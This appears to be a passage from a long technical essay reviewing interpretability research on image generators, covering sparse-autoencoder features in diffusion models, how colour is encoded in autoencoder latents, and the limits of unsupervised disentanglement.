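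Shahgir and colleagues then taught a smaller model names for the squiggles, using separate tasks that didn't involve comparing two pictures. Its accuracy rose from 29.0 per cent to 62.8 per cent with random strings of characters as names, 70.2 per cent with human names, and 86.0 per cent with ordinary nouns such as "anchor". In a second model, the random strings worked best. Calling a squiggle an anchor gives no information about its shape, so the benefit must come from having a label at all.

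Names helped, but so did training the smaller model directly on matching squiggles. It then scored 98.7 per cent on new squiggles and up to 99.4 per cent on mazes, which look quite different. These models therefore learn to overlook nameless detail through their usual training, and developers can train them not to.

Shahgir and colleagues did not test feature labelling, so we can only infer that labellers share this weakness. But the task is similar, since a labeller has to find what several pictures have in common, and Ferrando and colleagues used models from two of the families in this study, Gemma and InternVL. If the common property has no name, the labeller may describe a nearby object that does. The problem may be smaller in stronger models, because the main experiments used models with only 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen models made better use of what their activations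 contained. Steering avoids the comparison between pictures, but the language model still has to put the result into words.

### How a high score can hide the unnamed part

The imaginary unit from earlier matched trees with an IoU of 0.47, well above the score of the real table unit. But it could actually be responding to flecks of bright sky that show through leaves near the edge of a tree. Most of these flecks fall inside the area that a segmentation network marks as tree, and almost every tree in the dataset stands against the sky, so the unit would still get the label "tree".

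Other methods could easily give similar labels. "Tree" or "foliage" may well be the word in CLIP's vocabulary nearest to the unit's direction. The top-activating images all show trees, so a language model might write "leafy branches". A diffusion model given that description will probably draw leaves against a bright sky, and these pictures will activate the unit strongly. The description will therefore get a high score even though it omits the flecks.

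Ablation could mislead too. Removing the unit might leave every tree in place but fill in the gaps between the leaves. A person would see the difference, but the segmentation network would mark the same pixels as tree before and after. The measured effect would be close to zero, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the generator doesn't use the unit.

A researcher could catch the mistake with two more pictures, one of a leafy tree against a dark hillside, with no bright flecks, and one of a lace curtain in front of a sunlit window, with bright flecks but no leaves. If the unit is inactive on the tree and active on the curtain, "tree" is the wrong name. But the researcher would have to suspect that the flecks matter before thinking of this test, and nothing in the label or its score suggests that they do.

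## What can be recovered from a generator without any list of concepts?

By starting with the generator's own activations, researchers can find features they wouldn't have thought to look for, such as flecks of bright sky. Several methods search the activations for directions, which researchers name only after seeing how each one changes a picture. Researchers have recovered thousands of features from image generators this way and have changed pictures by steering with some of them. It is unclear how many of these features lack a name, because researchers didn't count them in most of the studies.

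### Directions of greatest variation

In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues gave a GAN many random inputs and recorded the activations at an early stage of the network. They then applied principal component analysis, which needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. They moved along one direction at a time, looked at the resulting pictures, and found controls for viewpoint, lighting and age, among others.

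The method assumes that the directions with the most variation are the ones a viewer would care about, and that separate visual properties lie at right angles. Suppose a layer has two units and the generator uses two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the features vary independently and by the same amount, the direction of greatest variation is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between them. The second direction is (0.45, −0.89), proportional to their difference. Moving along the first direction adds both features, and moving along the second adds one while removing the other, so neither direction isolates a feature. The method also returns no more directions than there are units, and it ranks a rare feature low because that feature adds little to the total variation.

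Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a denoising network that first shrinks the grid of activations and then enlarges it again. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) called the activations at the narrowest point, or bottleneck, "h-space". They found that adding the same direction there changed many different pictures in a similar way. But they trained each direction to make pictures better match a written description, using CLIP to score the match, so they had to describe each change before they could find its direction.

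Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, mention a later method, by Park and colleagues, that needs no description. It examines how the bottleneck activation h responds when the noisy input x changes by a small amount δ:

h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + Jδ

J is a matrix of rates of change. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the change δ that moves the bottleneck furthest for its size. This assumes that a large movement in the bottleneck means a meaningful change in the picture. The approximation holds only for small changes around one noisy input.

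### Features from a single step

The directions in an SAE's dictionary don't have to be at right angles, and they can outnumber the units. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that can generate a picture in one to four steps. With a single step, each part of the network runs only once, which makes its features easier to study.

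SDXL Turbo's denoising network has 11 blocks that take in the prompt through cross-attention. The researchers switched off each block in turn and chose the four that affected the picture most: down.2.1, in the half of the network that shrinks the grid; mid.0, at the bottleneck; and up.0.0 and up.0.1, in the half that enlarges it again.

Each SAE was trained on one block's updates, meaning the block's output minus its input. Subtracting the input removes what earlier blocks contributed. Pictures from 1.5 million prompts, with 256 positions in each, gave 384 million updates per block. Each SAE had 5,120 features, four times the number of units. With 10 features active at a time, the SAEs recovered 59 to 74 per cent of the variance, depending on the block.

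Surkov and colleagues tested whether the features were specific by using CLIP to measure the similarity among pictures that strongly activated the same feature. By this measure, SAE features were the most consistent in down.2.1, with an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for single neurons and 0.66 for the first 50 principal components. Random pictures scored 0.57, so the full set of principal components, at 0.58, was barely better than chance.

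The blocks seemed to have different roles. Switching off down.2.1 changed the size, orientation and framing of objects. Features in up.0.0 added local details, such as the buttons on a suit, and those in up.0.1 affected colour, texture and lighting. Users of the model already knew down.2.1 and up.0.1 as the "composition" and "style" blocks. The role of mid.0 remained unclear, because steering with its features had only subtle effects.

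Some measurements support this division. The researchers strengthened each feature by ten times its own activation and compared the pixels before and after, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 765. For down.2.1, pixels changed by about 129 where the feature was active and 106 where it wasn't. For up.0.1, the figures were 99 and 35, so its features acted much more locally. (The heading of the published table gives the two areas in the opposite order, but the accompanying text supports this reading.)

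### Do the features survive more steps?

Surkov and colleagues applied the same SAEs, without retraining, to SDXL Turbo running for four steps and to the original SDXL model, which they ran for 20 steps in one test and 25 in others. The SAEs still recovered much of the variance throughout, and the set of active features soon changed little from one step to the next. Steering also worked. A tiger-texture feature learned from one-step pictures put tiger stripes on a cat in the 25-step model.

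This transfer depended on a detail of classifier-free guidance, which starts from the network's prediction without the prompt and adds w times the difference the prompt makes. Suppose that adding a feature changes the network's prediction by c. If the researchers add the feature in both runs, c cancels out of the difference, and the guided prediction changes by only c. If they add it only in the run with the prompt, the change is w × c. If they also subtract it in the run without the prompt, the change is (2w − 1) × c. With w at 7.5, these changes are c, 7.5c and 14c. The real network is more complicated, but the experiment followed the same pattern. When the researchers added the tiger feature in both runs, no stripes appeared even at twice the strength, so a feature can look inert because of how someone steered with it.

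The researchers also trained an SAE on FLUX, whose denoising network is a transformer with no bottleneck. The SAE's features worked in a version of FLUX that takes 25 steps, although the researchers had to add each feature to the output of every layer from the 18th onwards.

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) ran into a different problem with FLUX in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. More than 99 per cent of their SAE features were "dead", meaning almost never active. The SAE still recovered over 60 per cent of the variance, because a few dozen directions accounted for most of it.

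Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. An SAE that ignores the second direction loses only one part in 10,001 of the variance, so training barely penalises the omission. Shabalin and colleagues solved this by rescaling the activations before training so that each direction varied by the same amount. Fewer than 30 per cent of the features were then dead. This rescaling needs no list of concepts, but it affects which structure the SAE finds.

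### Transferring features between pictures

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench to measure what the features do. It uses 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. The model draws both pictures from the same noise. The researchers then transfer features from the pig picture into the run that draws the bunny, in these steps:

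1. A segmentation network marks the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other.
2. For each feature, the researchers calculate its share of the total SAE activation inside each marked area. A feature that accounts for 6 per cent of the activation in the pig and 1 per cent in the bunny gets a score of 0.05.
3. They draw the bunny again, adding the features with the highest scores and subtracting those with the lowest.

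The benchmark uses words to choose the pictures and areas but not the features, so it can select a feature that nobody has named.

The researchers measured how closely the new picture matched the pig prompt and how much it differed from the original bunny. They compared SAE features with single neurons and with a simpler method that transferred a block's whole update. For a given amount of visible change, the SAE features came closest to the new prompt in eight of the nine kinds of edit, all except deleting objects. When they tried to remove a laptop from a lion's table, for instance, it could reappear elsewhere in the picture.

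Transferring the whole update was also highly effective, and the SAE's results approached those of the whole update as the researchers moved more features. The SAE's advantage was that it let them transfer only part of the difference between two pictures. That makes the features useful, but it doesn't show that the model divides its updates in this way.

The benchmark mostly selected features from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for other edits. It seldom selected features from down.2.1, which surprised the researchers because those features had strong effects when steered by hand.

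Some features work only in a suitable context, so a feature that has no effect when steered in one picture may still work in another. Shabalin and colleagues found that an anime-style feature in FLUX changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Features in SDXL Turbo's up.0.0 also seemed to need the right surroundings, much like the door units that produced no door in the sky.

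### Layout before there is anything to see

Most diffusion models take many steps, and researchers have trained separate SAEs at different points in the process. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained them for several layers and time steps, and used small classifiers to test how much visual information the activations contained. To study how features develop in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Tinaz and colleagues trained SAEs at the first, middle and last of 50 steps, on the bottleneck and on a block on each side of it.

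They wanted to know how early the activations reveal where things will be in the finished picture. They first built a dictionary by naming a feature after an object if the IoU between the feature's active area and the object's area was above 0.5. For a new picture, they looked up the most active features at each position and converted their names into word vectors, which are similar for words with related meanings. To find where a church would appear, they marked the positions whose vectors were close enough to the vector for "church".

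At the first step, the areas predicted from the bottleneck already matched the finished objects with an average IoU of about 0.26, although the network's own estimate of the final picture showed nothing recognisable. This overlap is modest, and a blob in the middle of every picture would also overlap many objects, but the bottleneck has only 8 by 8 positions, limiting how well any prediction can fit. Accuracy rose until about the middle of the run and then levelled off.

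Editing gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the layout can still change. In one experiment, the researchers tried to confine an object, such as a bee or a book, to a chosen quarter of the picture. In another, they steered the whole picture with features for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting. They counted a style edit as successful if CLIP judged the new picture more similar to the target than the old one. They also measured how much the style edits changed the picture, using a perceptual score called LPIPS that is 0 for identical pictures:

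| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeded | Change in picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance for the first column is 25 per cent. With early edits, the researchers could move objects, but trying to change the style rearranged the whole scene. With edits in the middle, they could change the style without changing the layout. Late edits changed only fine texture.

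The differences between stages are less certain than the table suggests. The researchers used a strength of 4,000 to move objects early in the run but only 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so weaker edits could explain part of the decline. The test for success on style is also lenient, because any rise in similarity counts. The average rise was 0.021 in the middle and no more than 0.007 at the other two stages, and these averages support the conclusion better than the percentages do.

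SDXL Turbo seems to follow a similar order within a single step. Surkov and colleagues suggest that its earlier blocks determine the composition and its later ones add details, colour and texture.

### One feature or many?

These changes over time make it harder to say what a feature is. At the first step, a direction might indicate roughly where a dog will be. Halfway through the run it might be active on the dog's body, and at the end it might affect only the fur. A researcher could call this one feature with a changing role or three features that share a direction. Top-activating images can't help the researcher decide, because they would show finished dogs for all three stages.

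Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each stage, which avoided mixing the stages but left no direct way to tell which features in one SAE corresponded to those in another. They matched their three style features across stages by comparing the word vectors of their labels. This can't work for a feature without a label. It may also have matched features that represent different styles, which is another possible reason why early style edits failed.

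Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained one SAE for all the time steps of each layer in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. To allow for changes over time, they adjusted each activation x before the SAE processed it:

x_mod = x × (1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift depend on the time step. If the same property produced an activation of 2 in a noisy picture and 8 in a cleaner one, a scale of 3 at the noisy step and 0 at the cleaner one would turn both activations into 8, so the same SAE feature could represent both.

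The time adjustment improved reconstruction slightly. On new pictures, the average squared error fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations rose from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each picture raised the cosine similarity more, to 0.962 without the time adjustment and 0.964 with it.

Huang and colleagues allowed 5 per cent of the features to be active. If that applies to their full dictionary of 73,728 features, about 3,700 could be active at once, for an activation of only 4,608 numbers. Having that many active features makes a good reconstruction much easier, but the list of them would be too long for anyone to read. The features shown included ones for "near", "far", "shadow" and an eagle's beak. The researchers found these features by collecting 1,000 pictures of each element they had chosen,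 so they used named concepts to decide which features to look at, although the SAE had learned without names.

An SAE trained on whole trajectories, like those of Yeung and colleagues, gives each feature its own course through the run. The difficulty is that much of an activation simply carries over from the step before. Their method, the residualized temporal SAE, removes the part that a linear prediction can account for:

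r_i = a_i − (W_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

Here a_i is the activation at step i, and r_i is the residual, the part that the previous activation doesn't predict. The researchers fitted the matrix W_i and the offset b_i to earlier runs. Suppose a property enters at the second of four steps with a value of 10 and then shrinks by a tenth at each later step. Its raw trajectory is (0, 10, 9, 8.1). If the prediction is 0.9 times the previous value, the residuals are (0, 10, 0, 0). An SAE feature can then represent when the property appeared without also describing its later values.

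The researchers then ran the predictions forwards to turn each feature back into a full trajectory. They compared this SAE with one trained on raw trajectories from six points in the run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the new SAE, 64 per cent of features acted mainly at one transition between those points, compared with 4 per cent in the raw-trajectory SAE. That measure uses the same linear predictions as the training. When the researchers used simple differences between steps instead, the figures were 59 and 37 per cent, a much smaller gap.

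For a more independent test, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt partway through a run, for example from a cat to a tiger. They made the change at one of four points and trained a simple classifier to identify the point from the resulting change in the SAE's features. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time:

| What the SAE learned from | Follows a feature over time | Correct using all features | Correct using five features |
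|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories of residuals | Yes | 45% | 40% |
| Raw trajectories | Yes | 31% | 33% |
| Residuals, with a separate SAE per step | No | 63% | 42% |
| All steps, with one shared SAE | Yes | 35% | 32% |

Separate SAEs did best when all features were used, since each feature belongs to a known step. But only the designs that span the run can follow a feature from one step to another, and the residual version was the most accurate of those. On a diffusion transformer, the residual version scored 62 per cent with five features, compared with 54 per cent for an SAE modelled on the one by Huang and colleagues and 33 per cent for chance. Its lead over that SAE disappeared when the researchers removed information about how large each change was.

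The residual SAE captured the activations themselves less accurately, recovering 47 per cent of their variance compared with 58 per cent for the SAE trained on raw trajectories. The researchers also studied only one layer in each model, and five features could be used to tell when a change entered but not what kind it was. Still, the method can follow a feature without a label, describing it by when it appears and where in the picture it is active.

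### Comparing real and generated pictures

Another way to find structure without naming it is to look for differences between generated pictures and photographs. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) gave the captions of 10,000 pictures from the web to four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then compared the real and generated pictures using an SAE with 32,000 features, which they had trained on DINOv2 activations.

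For each feature k, they calculated a score between 0 and 1:

δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real pictures)

The function σ(v) is 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so a feature that is equally active in both sets scores 0.5. The researchers called a feature suppressed if its score was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9. For example, if a feature's average activation fell from 3.0 in real pictures to 0.5 in generated ones, the difference would be −2.5 and the score 0.08, so the feature would count as suppressed.

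By this formula, a score below 0.1 requires a drop of at least 2.2. SAE activations here are never negative, so a feature that averages 1.5 in real pictures would still score 0.18, above the cut-off, even if it vanished from the generated ones. The cut-off therefore favours features that are common or strongly active, and could miss a rare detail that a generator never draws.

All four generators left features out more than they exaggerated them. Suppressed features included bird feeders, DVDs and the plain white areas of documents, which none of the generators reproduced well. Only Kandinsky failed to draw a pan. Exaggerated features included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and the shadows under animals, which became almost solid black. Scores correlated more strongly between the two versions of Stable Diffusion (0.82) than between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and either PixArt (0.41) or Kandinsky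 (0.46). Features that were rare in real pictures tended to show larger differences.

The comparison found white paper and animal shadows without anyone listing them in advance. However, the study can find only properties that DINOv2 represents. It also does not examine the generators' activations, so it does not show whether a suppressed feature is missing from them or is represented there but not drawn.

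### What happened to the features without labels?

The studies differ in how the researchers described features after finding them, and in what they recorded about the features that remained:

| Study | Features in each SAE | How the researchers described them | Features left without a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | 5,120 | Captions by GPT-4o | All those in three of the four blocks |
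| Tinaz and colleagues | 5,120 | Overlap with named objects | Not stated |
| Shabalin and colleagues | 64,000 in the labelling test | Descriptions by Gemini | Not stated |
| Huang and colleagues | Up to 73,728 | Search with pictures of chosen elements | Not stated |
| Yeung and colleagues | 3,840 | A few examples, with no systematic labels | Nearly all |
| Bohacek and colleagues | 32,000 | Selected examples | Not stated |

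The most useful evidence comes from Surkov and colleagues, who found GPT-4o's captions usable only for down.2.1, where it produced labels such as "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs". These captions had some value for predicting when a feature would be active. A feature was active somewhere in 60 per cent of the pictures generated from the prompts closest to its caption, compared with 6 per cent of random pictures.

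The captions were unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, which had 15,360 features in total. Yet the pictures that activated a feature in those blocks were almost as similar to one another as in down.2.1, with average CLIP similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.76. The features seem to respond to something consistent that GPT-4o did not describe. This evidence is indirect because CLIP compared whole pictures, and many of these features are active only in a small area.

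The researchers did better than GPT-4o. They could describe eight of the nine most active mid.0 features for a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo, including "bottom right part of faces" and one that followed the left border of the main object, and found the ninth hard to interpret. Nine features from one picture are too few to estimate what share of features people can describe, but they show that a failed caption doesn't mean a feature can't be described.

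An overlap rule can also leave describable features without labels. A feature for the shine along the rim of a glass would get no label under the rule Tinaz and colleagues used, because the rim covers too little of the glass for the IoU to exceed 0.5.

Two methods can get similar automatic scores while finding different kinds of features. Shabalin and colleagues compared their SAE with a method that builds its dictionary from actual activations instead of learned directions. Gemini's descriptions scored about equally well for both. But when the researchers looked for themselves, the SAE's features were mostly concrete things, such as hats and faces, while the other method's were mostly colours, textures and regions. Someone who used only the SAE might conclude that FLUX represents mainly objects.

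Some features may have no description because they represent nothing in the picture. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a particular corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspected that the SAE, which had to use a fixed number of features, used these when there were too few meaningful ones. But Surkov and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could predict where in the grid an SDXL Turbo activation came from with at least 95 per cent accuracy. If the same is true of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a corner feature could reflect location information in the generator's own activations.

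## What does an image autoencoder store in its code?

An image autoencoder has a known correct output, the picture it was given, which is partly why the commenter on Joseph and Nanda's post recommended studying autoencoders. A researcher can change one number in the code, decode the result and measure how much each pixel differs from the original.

Such measurements show whether the code holds enough information to rebuild the picture, but not how to divide that information into concepts. Suppose an autoencoder for pictures of a ball uses two numbers, z1 for the ball's size and z2 for its brightness. Another autoencoder could use their sum and difference, s = z1 + z2 and t = z1 − z2. Its decoder would compute z1 = (s + t)/2 and z2 = (s − t)/2, then draw the same ball. The reconstruction error would be identical for every picture, even though s and t each mix size and brightness.

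### What survives the compression

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a picture into a four-channel code 48 times smaller, losing information in the process. The developer madebyollin explains in notes on this autoencoder that the decoder generates new detail in place of what was lost. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Effective Tokenizers for Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy on 512 by 512 pixel ImageNet pictures as 27.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 per cent of the range from black to white.

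A sharp whisker in the decoded picture may therefore come from the decoder rather than the code. Developers have built other decoders for the same code, including a much larger one from OpenAI. Comparing the pictures two decoders produce from the same code could help separate detail stored in the code from detail added by the decoder, though both decoders might add the same detail.

Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder has the same architecture as the earlier Stable Diffusion autoencoder, but its developers trained it from scratch. According to madebyollin, the two autoencoders' codes are incompatible. A converter can translate between them, with some visible flaws, so the codes seem to hold much of the same information, arranged differently.

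The code's grid is also less like a small picture than it looks. In FLUX's autoencoder, each position lines up with an 8 by 8 block of pixels but affects a much wider area. Bradbury and Zhong changed the code at one position and decoded it. In pictures 256 pixels wide, half of the resulting change fell within about 16 pixels of that position, but the radius containing 90 per cent of it was about 105 pixels. They also compared the code of a blend of two pictures with the codes of the originals. More than half of the numbers in the blend's code lay outside the range between the corresponding numbers in the original codes, so blending two codes doesn't produce the code of the blended picture. They considered the early Stable Diffusion codes more picture-like, which makes those codes an easier place to start.

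### Colour in four channels

Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, gave Stable Diffusion's encoder 300 single-colour pictures varying in hue, saturation and brightness. Since each picture was uniform, they averaged its code over all positions, leaving four numbers per colour. They then applied principal component analysis, the method GANSpace used on generators.

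Three directions accounted for 55, 32 and 13 per cent of the variance, and the fourth for only 0.2 per cent. The researchers matched the largest to brightness. The other two were opponent axes, along which moving towards one colour means moving away from another. One runs between green and magenta, and the other between blue and orange. The angle in the plane of these two axes follows the hue around the colour wheel. The match was good but imperfect, with a correlation of 0.72 for brightness and a circular correlation of magnitude 0.69 for hue.

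To find out where the code stores shape, they encoded 80 grey pictures of simple patterns, set some channels to zero and decoded the rest. They scored the results with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. The last column below gives the share of the full code's improvement over an all-zero code that each channel achieved alone:

| Channel | Weight in brightness | Weight in green–magenta | Weight in blue–orange | Structure recovered alone |
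|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.28 | −0.04 | 4% |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.59 | Less than 1% |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.57 | 0.80 | 56% |

(The published table gives 4.34 per cent for channel 3, but its SSIM scores imply 0.45.)

Colour is mainly in channels 3 and 4, and each of the two colour axes combines both channels, at an angle of about 37 degrees. Channel 4 also carries a lot of shape. Channel 2 puzzled the researchers because it helped to encode brightness but recovered almost no structure. When they separated coarse patterns from fine ones, channel 2 alone recovered 28 per cent of the structure in the coarse patterns and none in the fine ones.

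The shape results are less certain than the colour results. Even the full code scored only 0.49 on these artificial patterns, whereas Chen, Han and colleagues measured 0.85 for the same autoencoder on photographs. The ranking also depends on the error measure. Channel 3 alone had a lower squared pixel error than all four channels together (0.062 against 0.072), but it was almost useless by SSIM.

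### The same colours in other autoencoders

In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) repeated the colour experiment on FLUX's autoencoder with 400 plain pictures. Three directions accounted for essentially all the variance. The colours formed a shape like two cones joined at their bases, with black and white at the tips. Lightness runs along the line between the tips, hue is the angle around that line, and saturation is the distance from it. In their geometric model, the maximum distance at lightness l is proportional to 1 − |2l − 1|, where l is 0 for black and 1 for white. Colours can therefore spread only a fifth as far at a lightness of 0.9 as at 0.5.

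To test this description, they estimated the colours of a picture while FLUX was still generating it, using only eight reference colours and without running the decoder. They also changed the colours of chosen objects by moving the code within the three-dimensional space. The autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image arranged plain colours in a similar way.

Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) used photographs in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* because plain pictures can't show how an autoencoder represents colour and shape together. They added a constant to one channel at every position and decoded the result. Small constants changed only the colour, but larger ones also altered edges and textures. Changing a channel usually shifted the picture towards a mixture of colours, and two channels could both turn it green. The researchers found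 the same brightness and opponent directions in five autoencoders with between 4 and 32 channels.

These directions are useful for steering. When a prompt specified a colour by numerical code, FLUX alone produced the right colour 6 per cent of the time on one set of web colours. Steering along the directions raised this to 81 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best rival method. On a second set of colours, the rival method did slightly better.

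### If nobody had the word "hue"

Colour scientists had described this arrangement decades earlier. Santamaria and colleagues explain that these scientists had derived one brightness axis and two opponent axes from the statistics of natural scenes, and had found similar axes in the early stages of primate vision. Autoencoder researchers therefore knew which pictures to make and recognised the colour wheel.

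A researcher without those names could still have found three directions in the codes of plain pictures, because principal component analysis doesn't require names. Anyone with normal colour vision could then have seen what changed around the circle. But the researcher would first have had to think of using plain pictures, which means already treating colour as separate from shape. Colour and shape vary together in ordinary photographs, so channel 4 might have looked like an uninterpretable mixture if the researcher had used those instead.

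Santamaria and colleagues also ran an analysis that comes closer to a search without names. They used small patches of photographs to fit a linear approximation of each encoder, then extracted the patterns it responded to most strongly. Grey and opponent-coloured patterns emerged in all five autoencoders. However, the researchers sorted the patterns by how much colour they contained, so they still knew what they were looking for. The linear approximations also accounted for only about 65 per cent of the response on average.

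The rest of the code is harder to interpret. FLUX's autoencoder has 16 channels, and plain colours vary along only three directions in them. Whatever the other 13 directions represent appears only in pictures with texture or shape. Researchers can isolate colour by making pictures that differ only in colour, but they can't do this for a property they haven't thought of.

### One number for each property

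One way around this would be to train an autoencoder that separates the properties by itself. For years, researchers hoped that each number in a code could match one factor of variation, such as an object's position, size or lighting. They call such a code disentangled. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) reported that autoencoders could learn basic visual concepts from raw pixels, including the "objectness" of things not in their training data. Disentanglement would also help people interpret the code, since Ross and colleagues found that people did much better with sliders that each controlled one property.

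The best-known method is the β-VAE, which Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. It is a kind of variational autoencoder, or VAE. For each number in the code, a VAE's encoder produces a mean μ and a noise level σ, and the decoder receives z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises this quantity:

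L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the picture x more accurately. The KL term measures how far the encoder's output for this picture, q(z|x), departs from a standard distribution p(z) that is the same for every picture. For a single number in the code, it equals:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1, the number is pure noise and carries no information about the picture. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.1, it is precise and carries 3.8 nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The setting β controls how heavily training penalises this information. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a higher value, which makes its pictures blurrier or less accurate.

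Burgess and colleagues trained a standard VAE (β = 1) and a β-VAE (β = 150) on pictures of a blurred spot in different places. The standard VAE spread the spot's two coordinates over four numbers in its code, and small changes to the code sometimes made the spot jump or split in two. The β-VAE used only two numbers, and changing them moved the spot smoothly.

They also measured which factors are worth storing when information is scarce. They gave a decoder the true factors of simple white shapes, added adjustable noise to each factor and gradually raised the total information allowed. At 3.1 nats the pictures showed only where the shape was. Its size appeared by 7.3 nats, its identity by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place produces a large pixel error, whereas a person would probably first mention whether the shape was a heart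 or a square.

The autoencoders in current image generators barely use this mechanism. According to Santamaria and colleagues, their developers set β to around a millionth because they want accurate pictures. Madebyollin therefore calls "VAE" something of a misnomer for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

### Why pictures alone can't choose the axes

Even a high β doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will find the right factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

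The size and brightness of the ball show why. Suppose z1 and z2 are independent and each follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2

u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2

Each new number has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and for jointly Gaussian numbers, zero covariance means independence. So u1 and u2 have the same distribution as z1 and z2. A decoder that undoes the rotation before drawing will produce the same balls as the original decoder, just as often. But raising u1 by 1 raises both size and brightness by 0.71, so each new number mixes the two factors completely.

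No method given only the pictures can determine which pair of numbers produced them. If it recovers z1 and z2 perfectly, it has failed to disentangle u1 and u2, and vice versa. Rotation is the simplest case, but the theorem shows that for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix all the factors without changing their joint distribution. If two factors are uniform, for example, the mixing can't be a simple rotation, because that would tilt the square of possible values.

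The theorem allows some sets of axes to be better for people than others. Anyone shown the balls would prefer size and brightness, but that preference comes from the observer, so it doesn't help when the observer has no concept of either factor.

### Twelve thousand autoencoders

Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods in practice, since real data might happen to suit them. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty settings per method, 50 random seeds and seven sets of pictures. The pictures were mostly simple synthetic scenes with known true factors, so the researchers could score each code in six ways.

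The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in scores. Method and penalty together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often beat a run with a good one.

Developers could tolerate this if they could recognise the lucky runs, but neither reconstruction error nor the other label-free measures the researchers tried reliably predicted disentanglement. The researchers also tried choosing settings on one set of pictures and using them on another. When they changed both the pictures and the disentanglement score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random model only 54.9 per cent of the time.

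Computing the disentanglement scores requires the true factors, either as labels or through the program that made the pictures. A code could separate an unnamed factor perfectly without scoring any higher, because nobody would have listed that factor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that even with labels, the scores are not always consistent about what counts as disentangled.

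### Assumptions that settle the axes

A set of factors is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Santamaria and colleagues describe several responses to the impossibility theorem. One is to give the model extra information about each picture. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that this can make the factors identifiable under certain conditions. The extra information is a form of supervision, though it needn't name the factors.

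Rolinek and colleagues found another answer in ordinary VAEs. The encoder adds noise to each number separately, so the KL term is lower for some axes than for others. Suppose a good reconstruction allows a noise level of at most 0.1 in the ball's size and 0.5 in its brightness. If size and brightness have separate numbers, the encoder can use those levels. If it rotates the axes by 45 degrees, size depends equally on both numbers, so both need a noise level of 0.1. This raises the KL term by about 1.5 nats, so training favours the unrotated axes.

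This preference disappears if size and brightness tolerate the same amount of noise. In Burgess and colleagues' pictures of a spot, for example, horizontal and vertical position matter equally, so this argument gives no reason to expect the model to store them separately. Zietlow and colleagues showed that VAEs disentangle the factors only when the way the pictures vary happens to match them. The argument therefore depends on assumptions about both the model and the data, as the theorem requires.

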